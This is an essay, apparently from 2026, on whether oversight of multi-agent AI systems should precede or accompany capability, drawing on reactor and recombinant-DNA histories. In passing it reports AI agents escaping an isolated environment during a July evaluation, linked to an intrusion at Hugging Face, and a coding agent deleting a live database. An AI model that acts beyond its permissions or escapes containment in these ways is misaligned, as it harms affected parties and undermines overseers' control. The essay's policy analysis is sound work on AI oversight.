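A company that runs all of its own agents is like an exchange. OpenAI's new monitoring rules followed the July intrusion within about six weeks, which puts them among the faster cases in the table. Agent IDs and logs that span companies look more like signed routes and the audit trail. They could arrive sooner if agents had to go through a few gatekeepers, such as payment networks or large cloud platforms, that refused unidentified agents. A neutral body for reporting incidents would not have to wait for the IDs or the logs.

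### Where the comparison is weak

The systems in these cases recovered from their failures. Exchanges cancelled many of the trades made at absurd prices on 6 May 2010, and YouTube's outage ended the same evening it began. The deaths in the air disasters were irreversible, but a collision over Arizona did not make the next one more likely. A failure involving AI agents might make another more likely, since agents at OpenAI could build on what earlier agents had left behind.

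Most of the failures were also obvious. A falling stock index or a missing airliner prompts an investigation even if no one has built a system to detect it. The exception was DigiNotar, whose false Google certificate worked for about seven weeks before a user noticed. Agents that work mainly inside companies could cause damage that stays hidden in the same way, and the time taken to discover it would add to the delays in the table.

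Technology changed slowly enough during these delays that late safeguards were still useful. Collision-avoidance equipment designed around the transponders of the 1970s still suited the airliners of 1993. But nine years of rising share prices made the thresholds of the first circuit breakers outdated. If a shared safeguard for AI agents took sixteen years, it would have to work on systems very different from the ones its designers had studied.

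The choice of cases is also biased. People write histories of famous disasters and the reforms that followed, so a search for oversight that came late will find many examples. Safeguards that were ready in time get less attention, because they may have prevented the disasters that people would have written about. Failures that led to no reform are also easy to overlook, and the routing accident of 1997 would be one of them if YouTube had not gone down eleven years later. These cases show that oversight can arrive decades late even when experts have asked for it, but we cannot use them to estimate how often that happens.

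## What made it possible to build oversight first elsewhere?

People feared both nuclear reactors and recombinant DNA, the technique of moving genes from one species into another, and had important safeguards working before either came into wide use. In both cases, this depended on circumstances that only partly apply to AI agents.

### The Chicago Pile

The first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, was a stack of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms, and the graphite made this more likely. Rods of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, kept a chain reaction from growing. On 2 December 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues began pulling the rods out.

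The team that built the pile had several ways to stop the reaction. The main system had ten hand-operated rods, any one of which was enough, according to the University of Chicago Magazine. Two electrically operated rods would go in automatically if the neutron count passed a set level. Another rod hung from a rope, and a physicist stood by with an axe to cut it. If all the rods failed, three men on a platform would flood the pile with a cadmium solution, as Atomic Archive's *Assembly for the Test* recounts. The team could therefore have used the axe during a power cut, or the solution if a rod jammed. All the methods relied on cadmium, but the team had already seen it hold the reaction down during construction.

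Each group rehearsed its part. Fermi then had the last rod withdrawn a little at a time. At each step he predicted where the neutron count would level off and checked the prediction before going further. Late in the morning an automatic rod slammed into the pile because someone had set its threshold too low. The false alarm showed that the safeguard worked before the pile had ever sustained a reaction. That afternoon the pile ran for 28 minutes and produced about half a watt.

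The Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* notes that the pile had no radiation shielding or cooling system, and that official historians later called it a "gamble" to run such an experiment in a crowded city. At half a watt, the pile hardly needed cooling. Fermi's team had safeguards ready for this experiment and left those for larger reactors until later.

### From one pile to licensed reactors

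Engineers at Hanford, the wartime site in Washington State where reactors made plutonium for bombs, spoke of "lines of defense". According to *Defense in Depth*, a short history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, these included sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, and backup cooling and power. A "last ditch" device would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators' lives.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then regulated reactors, carried this approach into civilian power. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) traces it to a March 1956 letter from the AEC's acting chairman to a senator. The letter listed three tasks: identify every accident that could release unsafe amounts of radioactive material, make such accidents very unlikely, and use containment and isolation to protect the public if one happened. The first full-scale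 American civilian plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, started up in December 1957. The AEC could insist on these precautions because no company could run a reactor without its licence.

Regulators did not need to know exactly how reactors would fail. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the ultimate purpose of defence in depth as compensating for uncertainty, including uncertainty that comes from little experience with a new technology. For about thirty years, as Drouin and colleagues show, engineers defined defence in depth by its barriers and layers. Risk estimates became part of it only in the mid-1990s. Defining it by layers made it possible to build them early, but it also meant that a plant could have all of them without anyone having measured how well they worked together.

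### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, although the plant was licensed and had several layers of safeguards. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought it had closed because of a control-room light, which showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close. Other readings suggested that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, which had started automatically. Misleading instruments had led one safeguard, the trained operators, to weaken another. The containment building, the outermost safeguard, held in most of the radioactive material.

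A Nuclear Regulatory Commission task force concluded later that year that "there is a limit to the effectiveness of any level of prevention". Drouin and colleagues quote its reasons, which included unexpected interactions between systems and operators, and undetected shared faults.

Part of this was knowable in advance. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators had also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power and escaped damage, but the lesson did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island. After the 1979 accident, regulators strengthened operator training, and the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to evaluate plants and share lessons among them. Even in an industry that built its barriers first, these improvements came only after an accident, much as airlines began sharing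 reports of near misses only after the crash of TWA 514.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. The virus could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably, and a colleague phoned Berg to ask why he wanted to do it. Berg later dropped the experiment (Cobb, 2025, *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*). At a 1973 conference, other scientists asked the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks.

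The academy's committee, chaired by Berg, published a letter in July 1974 asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until they understood the hazards better. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a US government agency that funds biomedical research, to write safety rules, and called for an international meeting.

That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. The organisers invited 155 people, 21 of them journalists, and paid for it largely with federal money, according to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. The participants agreed almost unanimously that most of the research could go ahead with suitable containment.

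*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment and matched them to the estimated risk of each kind of experiment. It called for protection to be "greater at the beginning" and to change as scientists learned more. The statement acknowledged that many of the hazards might prove less serious or less likely than people feared. It judged a few experiments, such as copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes, too dangerous for any existing laboratory.

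NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes their four levels of physical containment. At the lowest, P1, scientists worked much as they would in a hospital microbiology laboratory. P3 required air to flow inwards through the whole laboratory, and at P4 people worked through gloves fixed to airtight cabinets. The guidelines also defined three levels of biological containment, which relied on weakened bacteria. Scientists could, for example, make the bacteria depend on nutrients rarely found outside the laboratory, so this second barrier would still work if someone spilled a culture.

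Scientists' voluntary restraint gave NIH about two years to write its guidelines on recombinant DNA research, and might not have lasted much longer. NIH's director, Fredrickson, recalled in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the voluntary agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists". Federal law required a study of the guidelines' environmental effects, which could have taken years, so Fredrickson issued the guidelines first and finished the study in October 1977.

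### Loosening the rules

Fredrickson thought it was clear within six months that the guidelines needed revision. The molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew that *E. coli* K-12, the usual laboratory strain, was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. At a workshop in June 1977, specialists agreed that the strain was harmless and that adding foreign DNA could not make it dangerous.

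The guidelines hardly changed for another year and a half. NIH had promised frequent revisions but had not created a procedure for making them, and opponents of the research focused their objections on the process. The new version, which took effect in January 1979, lowered many containment levels and let anyone propose further changes, subject to public comment and an open meeting. After that, NIH revised the guidelines about every three months.

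*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for the US Congress, describes how NIH relaxed its rules. NIH lowered the containment requirements for many experiments with the K-12 strain in January 1980. In July 1981 it exempted research with the strain, which was used in about 80% of all recombinant DNA studies. Two scientists proposed making the remaining rules voluntary, but in 1982 NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions that received NIH money.

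Talbot wrote in 1983 that scientists had made millions of recombinant organisms without demonstrating any actual hazard. This record is good evidence that a regulator can begin with strict rules and relax them without giving them up, but weak evidence that the rules prevented a disaster, because the record would likely be the same if the experiments had been safe all along. By contrast, there was never much doubt that nuclear reactors were dangerous.

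### What critics say about Asilomar

Some scientists thought the pause was too cautious. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later called it "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations, a history of science magazine. Fredrickson replied that uncertainty about a risk is a compelling reason for caution, and that scientists should respond the same way next time. Fredrickson has the better argument about 1974, when nobody had the evidence that later reassured people. The complaint about excessive caution is stronger for the period after June 1977, when specialists had that evidence but the rules hadn't changed.

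Another criticism is that the meeting was too narrow. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened it by ruling out discussion of biological weapons, although he thought recombinant DNA might be the most powerful technology for making them. One working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against military uses, but the organisers left this out. Baltimore explained that participants disagreed about whether any experiments should be off limits in principle. Shortly after the conference, an official told him that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already covered new weapons.

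Cobb writes that the Soviet Union, which signed that convention, had begun developing weapons with recombinant DNA before Asilomar. A sentence in the conference statement would hardly have stopped a secret government programme. But the critics are right that the containment levels dealt only with accidents, so their success is weak evidence about oversight of people who intend harm.

Critics also object that the scientists were regulating themselves. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), Shobita Parthasarathy argues that the meeting reinforced the idea that only scientific experts should guide the rules. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that such self-regulation may win scientists autonomy for a while but eventually breeds distrust. Protecting that autonomy was part of the meeting's aim. *Trust in Science*, a paper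 on gene editing, quotes Berg recalling that scientists feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions".

Berg and Singer (1995) defend the conference in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, saying it began an exceptional era of public discussion of science policy. NIH was more open than the conference had been. It held a public hearing before issuing the guidelines, and from late 1978 its advisory committee had to include at least six members with expertise in fields such as law, public attitudes or public health.

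The fear of crippling restrictions also proved exaggerated in at least one place. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a board of residents, including a nurse, an engineer and a social worker, to study them. Talbot reports that the board heard more than 75 hours of testimony and recommended allowing the research, with a few restrictions beyond NIH's.

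A broader group at Asilomar might have improved the rules. Infection specialists could have argued for looser containment of K-12, and experts on biological weapons could have argued for addressing deliberate misuse.

### Do AI agents meet the same conditions?

The two histories suggest five conditions that made it easier to build oversight first.

| Condition | Reactors | Recombinant DNA | AI agents in 2026 |
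|---|---|---|---|
| Few actors | One team in 1942, licensed operators later | Specialised laboratories | Many companies and individuals |
| Someone with leverage | A government that could refuse a licence | A funder that could withhold money | Owners, over their own agents only |
| A hazard that experts can describe in advance | Yes | Yes, though they overestimated it | Partly |
| Little commercial pressure | Yes in 1942, less so later | Yes at first | No |
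| Containment in steps | Yes | Yes | Possible |

Oversight is easier to build when there are few actors, but leverage over them probably matters more. By 1983 thousands of laboratories used recombinant DNA, and NIH could still make most academic ones in the United States follow its rules because it funded them. It could not compel companies to do the same. In 1977 Congress considered 16 bills on recombinant DNA, several of which would have extended the rules to industry, and passed none. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) reports that commercial work soon made up at least 95% of the technique's use.

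Local governments filled part of the gap because they could regulate biotechnology companies' buildings and waste. In 1982 a technician at Biogen's laboratory in Cambridge poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink, and the company's president sampled water from nearby sewers and answered to city officials. Companies came to value local rules because the rules made it easier to predict where they could invest safely.

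A business can start using agents without a research grant or a new drain. Developers and cloud companies can set conditions for agents that run on their services, which gives them some of the leverage that NIH had. They have much less leverage over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Once people have copies, the developer cannot recall them or make users install a monitor. If the most capable models are closed, their developers could introduce a safeguard before a new ability spreads, but only until an open model catches up.

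A company that runs all its own agents is closer to Fermi's position, since it can decide what they may do and when to stop them. But Fermi's team could not run the pile without some way to control it, while agents work well without a log or a monitor, so the company has to choose to add these. OpenAI, for example, left its monitor out of the July evaluation.

Commercial pressure makes that choice harder. When the Asilomar participants met, recombinant DNA had no practical application yet. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how business interest was already growing. Stanford applied for a patent in November 1974, during the pause, and the biotechnology company Genentech was founded in 1976. But few people stood to lose sales if an experiment waited a year. By contrast, companies already sell AI agents and rely on them, so a delay has an immediate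 cost.

Experts can describe some hazards of agents in advance, such as a purchasing agent that overspends. They find it harder to predict what a large group of agents will do together, such as set up the message board at OpenAI. Biologists did not have to predict every harmful organism, because a sealed laboratory holds them all. An isolated computing environment offers similar protection as long as the isolation holds, and in July it failed. Isolation also suits less of the work agents do. A scientist can study a bacterium without letting it out, but an agent that books flights or pays suppliers has to act in the outside world.

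Containment in steps is the easiest condition for agents to meet, since owners can widen an agent's permissions gradually. NIH could loosen its rules based on past experiments because the K-12 strain it exempted in 1981 was essentially the same one specialists had judged harmless in 1977. A company, however, may replace the model behind its agents within months, and would then have to check whether its earlier evidence still applied.

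## What are the arguments for building oversight first?

The histories of nuclear reactors and recombinant DNA show that people can build important safeguards early under the right conditions. Whether they should do so for groups of AI agents depends on how much harm waiting would do. Unsafe protocols could become hard to replace, and agents could become too numerous for the safeguards to handle. People might also fail to notice when they should stop waiting, or lose records that nobody can recreate. Careful companies might lose business to careless ones.

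### Shared protocols are hard to replace

If agents come to depend on a few protocols that lack safeguards, adding the safeguards later will be slow. A protocol becomes more useful as more companies adopt it, and a company that leaves for a safer one loses contact with everyone who stays. Chan and colleagues add that the benefits of moving may appear only after enough others have moved too. Every company could therefore prefer the safer protocol and still have good reason not to go first, as happened with internet routing.

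Today's agent protocols offer little support for human oversight. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, compared five protocols, including MCP and A2A, against six functions that a group of agents would need to make decisions under supervision. None of the five specified when agents should refer a decision to a person, and only two supported an audit record, both partially. With two points for full support and one for partial support, the protocols together scored 6 out of 60. The score exaggerates the problem for human oversight, because two of the six functions were voting among agents and preserving minority views. It also covers only what is in the specifications, and companies can build more on top of them.

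A protocol can become popular in this state. *RFC 5218*, a 2008 document by Thaler and Aboba on why internet protocols succeed, lists protection against threats as a factor in "wild success" (growth far beyond the original plans) but not as a basic condition for success.

Recent experience with the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the strongest evidence against lock-in. In July 2026, its maintainers reported on the MCP blog that developers were downloading its software kits almost half a billion times a month. In the same post, they released a version with a redesigned core, which the blog had earlier called the largest revision since launch. Kang and Diponegoro also estimate that extensions could narrow the gaps they found within 6 to 12 months. Similarly, Reid and colleagues point out that encrypted web connections became nearly universal after the organisation Let's Encrypt began issuing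 the necessary certificates automatically and for free.

However, developers had asked for the MCP redesign because it made their own servers more reliable and easier to expand, whereas oversight often benefits someone else, such as the person an agent might harm. A2A already lets anyone add extensions, yet Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had proposed one for any of their six functions. MCP has supported a standard way of controlling access since March 2025 but does not enforce it. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) counted 12,520 publicly reachable MCP services in April 2026, many of them running without that standard. Let's Encrypt succeeded because it removed the cost of certificates for each website, but agent identity still has no comparable issuer.

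People can rewrite a shared protocol fairly quickly, but they may struggle to get everyone to use a safeguard that mainly protects others. Even a rewrite takes longer once many people depend on the old version. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP's new policy requires at least 12 months between marking a feature for removal and removing it.

Delay can also remove an incentive for agents to use monitored channels. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that agents had trouble with websites designed for people, so a website could attract them to a separate, monitored entrance by making it easier to use. They warned that this opportunity might not last. By June 2026, *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* had concluded that technical limits were no longer the main obstacle to agents' use of the web. It calls for a public debate about how much access agents should have, before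 platforms and developers decide privately. *Governance by Design* (2026) similarly argues for building institutions around OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, while its network of agents is still relatively simple.

### What growth does to a late start

Tomašev and colleagues warn that if shared protocols make it almost free to connect agents, the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards. The argument assumes that the number of agents grows exponentially and safeguards take a long time to build.

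Suppose people start building a safeguard on the day they first need it. If its lead time is L months and the number of interacting agents doubles every D months, the number of agents grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) before the safeguard works. With a lead time of 24 months, that factor is 16 if the number of agents doubles every 6 months, and about 2.5 if it doubles every 18 months.

| Lead time | Agents double every 6 months | Agents double every 18 months |
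|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 times as many | 1.3 times as many |
| 12 months | 4 times as many | 1.6 times as many |
| 24 months | 16 times as many | 2.5 times as many |

The number of agents reaches 16 times its starting level only on the last day of the wait. Over the whole 24 months, agents' total working time without the safeguard is about 5.4 times what it would be without growth, or 1.6 times with the slower doubling. Growth matters more if the danger comes from interactions between agents, because the number of possible pairs rises with the square of the number of agents. Sixteen times as many agents could form about 256 times as many pairs, although most of those pairs would never interact.

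To have the safeguard ready on time, people would have to start work 24 months before it is needed. With the faster growth, only one-sixteenth as many agents would exist then as when the safeguard is needed, and it would be hard to persuade anyone to fund the work. With the slower growth, 40% as many would exist.

The safeguards that most need this early start are those that take longest to put in place. OpenAI expanded its monitoring about six weeks after the July intrusion. Even if the number of agents doubled every 6 months, it would grow by only about 17% in that time. It could grow much more before many companies adopt a shared safeguard, since comparable safeguards in other fields took years or decades.

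Some measures have recently grown faster than assumed in the table. *InterSAGE* (2026) cites surveys that put downloads of MCP's software kits at over 97 million a month in early 2026. If that figure is comparable with the one from July, downloads doubled every two to three months. But downloads are a poor measure of the number of agents, because automated systems can download the same kit repeatedly. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) cites figures from the consulting firm KPMG, in which the share of organisations deploying agents rose from about 11% to 42% between the first and third quarters of 2025, doubling about every three months. That share can double only once more before almost every organisation has agents, after which any growth would have to come from more agents in each organisation.

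Tomašev and colleagues also give a reason to expect slower growth. When businesses adopted electricity and computers, they first had to reorganise, and measured productivity fell for a while before it rose, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. If agents remain expensive to deploy, the network will stay sparse and there will be more time to build safeguards. Reid and colleagues describe one obstacle to deployment. Risk assessors are used to listing everything a new system might do before they approve it, which they can't do for a general-purpose agent, so many agents never get past the experimental stage.

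These obstacles slow down companies more than individuals. Someone who installs a personal agent at home doesn't need a risk department's approval, and that agent may soon deal with businesses and other agents. The speed argument is therefore strongest for the open internet, where the safeguards also take longest to build. Even there, the calculation only counts how many agents work without a safeguard, while the harm depends on what they do. A few agents that control payments could cause more damage than a sixteenfold increase in agents that book restaurants.

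### Waiting for a signal that may not come

Anyone who plans to wait until agents become capable before building a safeguard needs to know when that happens. For a single AI model, the signal could be a test result before release, but a patchwork AGI may have no clear moment of arrival and may not be recognised at first.

Companies can miss smaller changes too. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes financial firms that first use agents only to support their staff's decisions, then gradually relax the rules on human confirmation and let the agents do more. Eventually, without anyone having decided on the change, an agent can act like a high-risk system while its owner still governs it as a cautious pilot project.

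A sceptic could reply that people should look harder for the signal. Observers could track the signs mentioned earlier, such as the hardest tasks that a coalition of agents can complete. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching trends as well as thresholds, in case capability grows too smoothly to cross an obvious line. If people saw a rising trend, they could start work before the need became urgent.

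But someone would have to build the system that measures the trend. Reid and colleagues write that no platform sits between all the agents on the open internet, so nobody can see the whole population. Methods for combining many partial views are at an early stage. Observers would also have to track agents that people delete, restart and copy. This reply to the recognition argument therefore implies that at least one safeguard, network monitoring, has to come first.

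The warning would also have to come early enough. If a safeguard took 24 months to build and the number of agents doubled every six months, work would have to start when the network had one-sixteenth as many agents as would make the safeguard necessary. If people recognised the need six months after it arose, then by the time the safeguard was ready, 32 times as many agents would be working without it as when the need arose.

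The argument is weaker inside one company. A bank can test all its agents together and choose a signal in advance, such as the first proposal to let them move money. It then has to stick to that choice when staff keep asking for small exceptions.

### Records that nobody kept

Most safeguards that start late still protect people from then on. A log still works too, but it has no record of what happened before it started.

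Suppose the bank in the earlier example discovers that Agent C has been misreading one type of company filing for a year. If the bank kept logs, it can find the affected reports and check the loans that depended on them. Without logs, it would have to redo the year's analyses. Any logging it adds after the discovery can't recover the missing records from that year.

Public records don't fill this gap. According to Reid and colleagues, AI incident databases mostly contain harms that became public, so they overrepresent dramatic cases, such as when a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database. Companies discover subtler failures internally and rarely share them. Chan and colleagues add that the company running one agent may never see how that agent's messages affected another company's agent. A useful record of such an incident would need information from both companies.

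Nobody yet knows which details of agents' activity will matter, so companies could spend a lot on recording the wrong ones. The logs could also be stolen, and Chan and colleagues warn that a thief could use them to work out which agents were worth attacking.

Limiting who can access the data and how long companies keep it would reduce this danger. Companies also have a reasonable idea of what to record first. Tomašev and colleagues suggest recording prompts, tool calls, the agent's outputs and the state of its environment. Reid and colleagues would also record how each agent interpreted what it received, which can show investigators where a false belief began. Even an incomplete record is more useful than none, and companies can expand what they record later.

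A company can start keeping logs without anyone else's agreement, but it may have to do so deliberately. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP's developers have proposed phasing out the protocol's own log messages and suggest using outside tools such as OpenTelemetry instead. These specialised tools may well produce better logs, but only for operators who set them up.

This argument for early recording is hard to dispute, but it has little bearing on when to build a circuit breaker or write a liability law. People who would rather learn from experience than design everything in advance have particular reason to accept the argument, because they will need a record of that experience.

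### Careful suppliers may lose customers

Safety checks cost money and slow agents down. Tomašev and colleagues argue that safer agents may therefore lose business to agents without the checks, which could start a race to the bottom. Gardhouse and colleagues note that close oversight can undermine the reason for buying an agent, which is that it works on its own.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two suppliers offer the bank a version of Agent C. The careful supplier charges $1.10 per report and makes a serious error in 1 in 500 reports. The other charges $1.00 and makes a serious error in 1 in 100. Each error costs $50 in total, and people outside the bank may bear some of that cost.

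| Cost per report | Careful supplier | Cheaper supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $1.10 | $1.00 |
| Average cost of errors to everyone | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Total cost to everyone | $1.20 | $1.50 |
| Total cost to the bank if it bears a tenth of the losses | $1.11 | $1.05 |

If the bank bears all the losses and knows the error rates, it will choose the careful supplier, and the market will reward safety without outside help. The careful supplier can lose the sale if the bank can't tell the suppliers apart, because the bank then has no reason to pay more. It can also lose the sale if most of the losses fall on others, because the cheaper supplier is then the better deal even for a bank that knows the error rates.

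Certification could solve the first problem. Chan and colleagues suggest that it could start a race to the top if companies chose to deal only with agents that had good certificates. Tomašev and colleagues want certified agents to command higher prices, but they acknowledge that the risks of complex tasks are often hard to estimate in advance. Certification does much less to solve the second problem, which requires either checks that every supplier has to carry out or liability rules that make someone pay for harm to outsiders.

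Businesses already have some reasons to be careful. Reid and colleagues found that companies tend to tightly restrict agents that deal with customers, because a failure would damage the company's reputation and some sectors are regulated. Chan and colleagues expect strong demand for tools that let users review an agent's actions, since these make agents more useful. Setting minimum oversight requirements too early could also add unnecessary costs, which small suppliers would find hardest to bear.

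These incentives work best for failures that customers notice and pay for. Chan and colleagues doubt that companies will give users enough control where doing so would reduce the companies' income. They point to social media companies, which have given users little control over sensational content, possibly because such content keeps people looking at advertisements. An AI company might similarly hesitate to let users limit purchases that earn it money.

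Competition may make a common minimum standard necessary, but that alone doesn't mean the standard has to come early. The case for setting it early depends on companies resisting it more strongly once they have built their prices and products around not having one. This is plausible, since exchanges and brokers fought for years over who should pay for the audit trail. But a visible disaster could also weaken the resistance, as several did in aviation.

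### "Should come first" and "will come first"

All five arguments are reasons to build oversight first, but they don't show that people will do it, and some give reasons to expect that they won't. If companies that add safeguards lose ground to competitors, few will add them voluntarily. If nobody can tell when a network has become capable, nobody will know when to start building safeguards. The stronger these arguments are, the less anyone can rely on safeguards being built early without a deliberate effort.

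Tomašev and colleagues present their layers as a proposal and describe their paper as a call to action. Although the proposal can be excellent even if nobody carries it out, an argument that these layers will make a future group of agents safe fails if the layers aren't in place when they are needed.

Any estimate of risk should therefore include the chance that the layers arrive in time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a group of agents has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident if all the layers work and a 20% chance if they don't. Planners who assume the layers will be working would estimate the risk at 1%. If there is a 90% chance that the layers will be working in time, the risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%, nearly three times as high. If the chance is 50%, the risk is 10.5%. Improving the layers would barely reduce that figure, because 10 of the 10.5 percentage points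 come from the possibility that they are late.

A requirement alone doesn't give companies a way to oversee their agents. AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents, requires companies to prevent unauthorised actions, but *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* notes that the standard doesn't specify how to do this while the agents are running. A company could intend to meet the requirement and still have no working way to do so when it deploys its agents.

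If oversight layers must be in place before capable multi-agent systems are deployed, planners don't have to predict when those layers will be ready. But this approach works only if someone enforces the requirement, including against companies that would profit from ignoring it.

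## What are the arguments for building it alongside capability?

People can build oversight first only if they know what to build. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that they rarely know this in time. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't tell what harm it will do. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that once the harm is apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

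Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908, manufacturers could still have changed almost anything about its design, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. Today people understand the pollution well, but reducing it means changing many things that now depend on the car.

This dilemma doesn't favour waiting. People will know more later, but they will be less able to act on what they know. They will also learn little by waiting unless someone uses the technology in the meantime because, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, its effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into the economy. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that developers keep deploying AI in high-stakes settings, where people may recognise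 a problem only after serious harm has occurred.

Collingridge thought people could escape the dilemma by making decisions whose mistakes they could notice quickly and fix cheaply. He preferred many small units to a few large ones, and low fixed costs when the cost of a correction was unknown. People who want to build oversight alongside capability rely on much the same idea. They would start with simple safeguards, watch what agents do, and revise the safeguards before too many people depend on them.

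### Behaviour that nobody has seen

It is hard to design a monitor for behaviour nobody has observed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that developers can't list everything an agent might do wrong, because they design agents to work without step-by-step instructions. Testing long sequences of actions also costs far more than testing single answers, so most organisations that use agents can't afford to do it thoroughly.

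OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company trained to work alone for long periods. Staff began using it internally, under monitoring, and saw failures that OpenAI's tests had not covered. Many safety controls judge each action separately, but some of the trouble came from sequences of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence and can halt the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them than before, and it judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

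OpenAI concludes that the episode supports releasing models gradually and learning from their use. The replay is modest evidence because it tested the safeguards on the kind of failure they were built to catch. OpenAI also reports no serious problem since restoring access, but only several weeks had passed by the time of its report.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day its staff linked their own agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face. In the episode the account describes, people were watching the model and could pause it, but the evaluation behind the intrusion ran without OpenAI's usual monitor. A company needs some oversight in place from the start if it is to learn safely from experience.

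Many safeguards also work against failures that nobody has described in advance. A log can record behaviour that nobody expected, and a stop command can end it. Nuclear engineers built barriers and containment before they knew all the ways a reactor could fail. The difficulty of predicting behaviour is therefore a good reason to develop specialised detectors gradually, but a weak reason to postpone logging or a way to stop agents.

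Mitchell and colleagues also oppose postponing oversight. They argue that tests will miss some failures, so people have to judge agents' actions as they happen. In their view, developers should give those people's needs the same priority as the agents' capability. A developer who followed this advice would design each new version of an agent together with the tools for supervising it.

Proponents of building oversight alongside capability dispute the claim that better-trained agents will make human oversight obsolete. They argue that this claim assumes advances nobody has demonstrated, while laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. They add that developers who train agents on users' approval may reward agents for seeming trustworthy, so the training can't replace an independent check.

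### OpenAI's case for learning from each release

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, in which case developers could prepare only by treating today's systems with much more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI says this is why it initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, also supports releasing weaker systems along the way, to avoid having only one chance to get things right.

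Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release, disagrees with this history. He thinks the caution was justified at the time and fully consistent with iterative deployment. If he is right, a company can release its systems step by step and still hold one back when it doesn't yet understand the risks.

Iterative deployment works best when each system is similar enough to the last for the lessons to carry over. OpenAI accepts that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive. A better orchestrator could suddenly make a group of agents unlike earlier ones. The approach also assumes that someone controls the release and can withdraw it. Nobody can pause a network of agents with thousands of owners the way OpenAI could pause its long-running model.

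OpenAI writes that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. It applies the same reasoning to law in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, where it asks governments to agree on safeguards now and strengthen them as capabilities grow.

Since July, OpenAI has moved closer to building oversight first, at least for its most advanced models. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of the kind that preceded the July incident. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports a further proposal that would require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate each time a model reaches an agreed capability threshold. A developer can therefore learn from each release and still require certain safeguards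 before the next step.

### Safeguards that need capable AI

Chan and colleagues suggest that commitment devices could wait until agents can make complex agreements. A smart contract, a program that makes a payment automatically under set conditions, can already enforce some digital agreements. But an agreement about a building might depend on its physical condition, which the program can't check without a reliable source of data. Engineers who built an elaborate system now would have to guess what agents will want to agree on and what data will be available.

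However, agents might also use these devices to promise not to do something risky as long as others hold back too. Postponing the devices would also postpone this use, and engineers would then need enough warning of the relevant ability to build the devices in time. Chan and colleagues take no position on which kinds of infrastructure should have priority.

Good monitoring may itself require capable AI. In a large market, agents could interact far more often than people can check, so Tomašev and colleagues expect overseers to need AI tools. Chan and colleagues think AI may eventually be better than people at noticing bad behaviour, and point out that language models already help to find security flaws in real software. OpenAI looks for safety methods that become more effective as models improve. For example, formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification,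 has been too laborious for people to use widely, but OpenAI hopes future AI will make it practical on a large scale.

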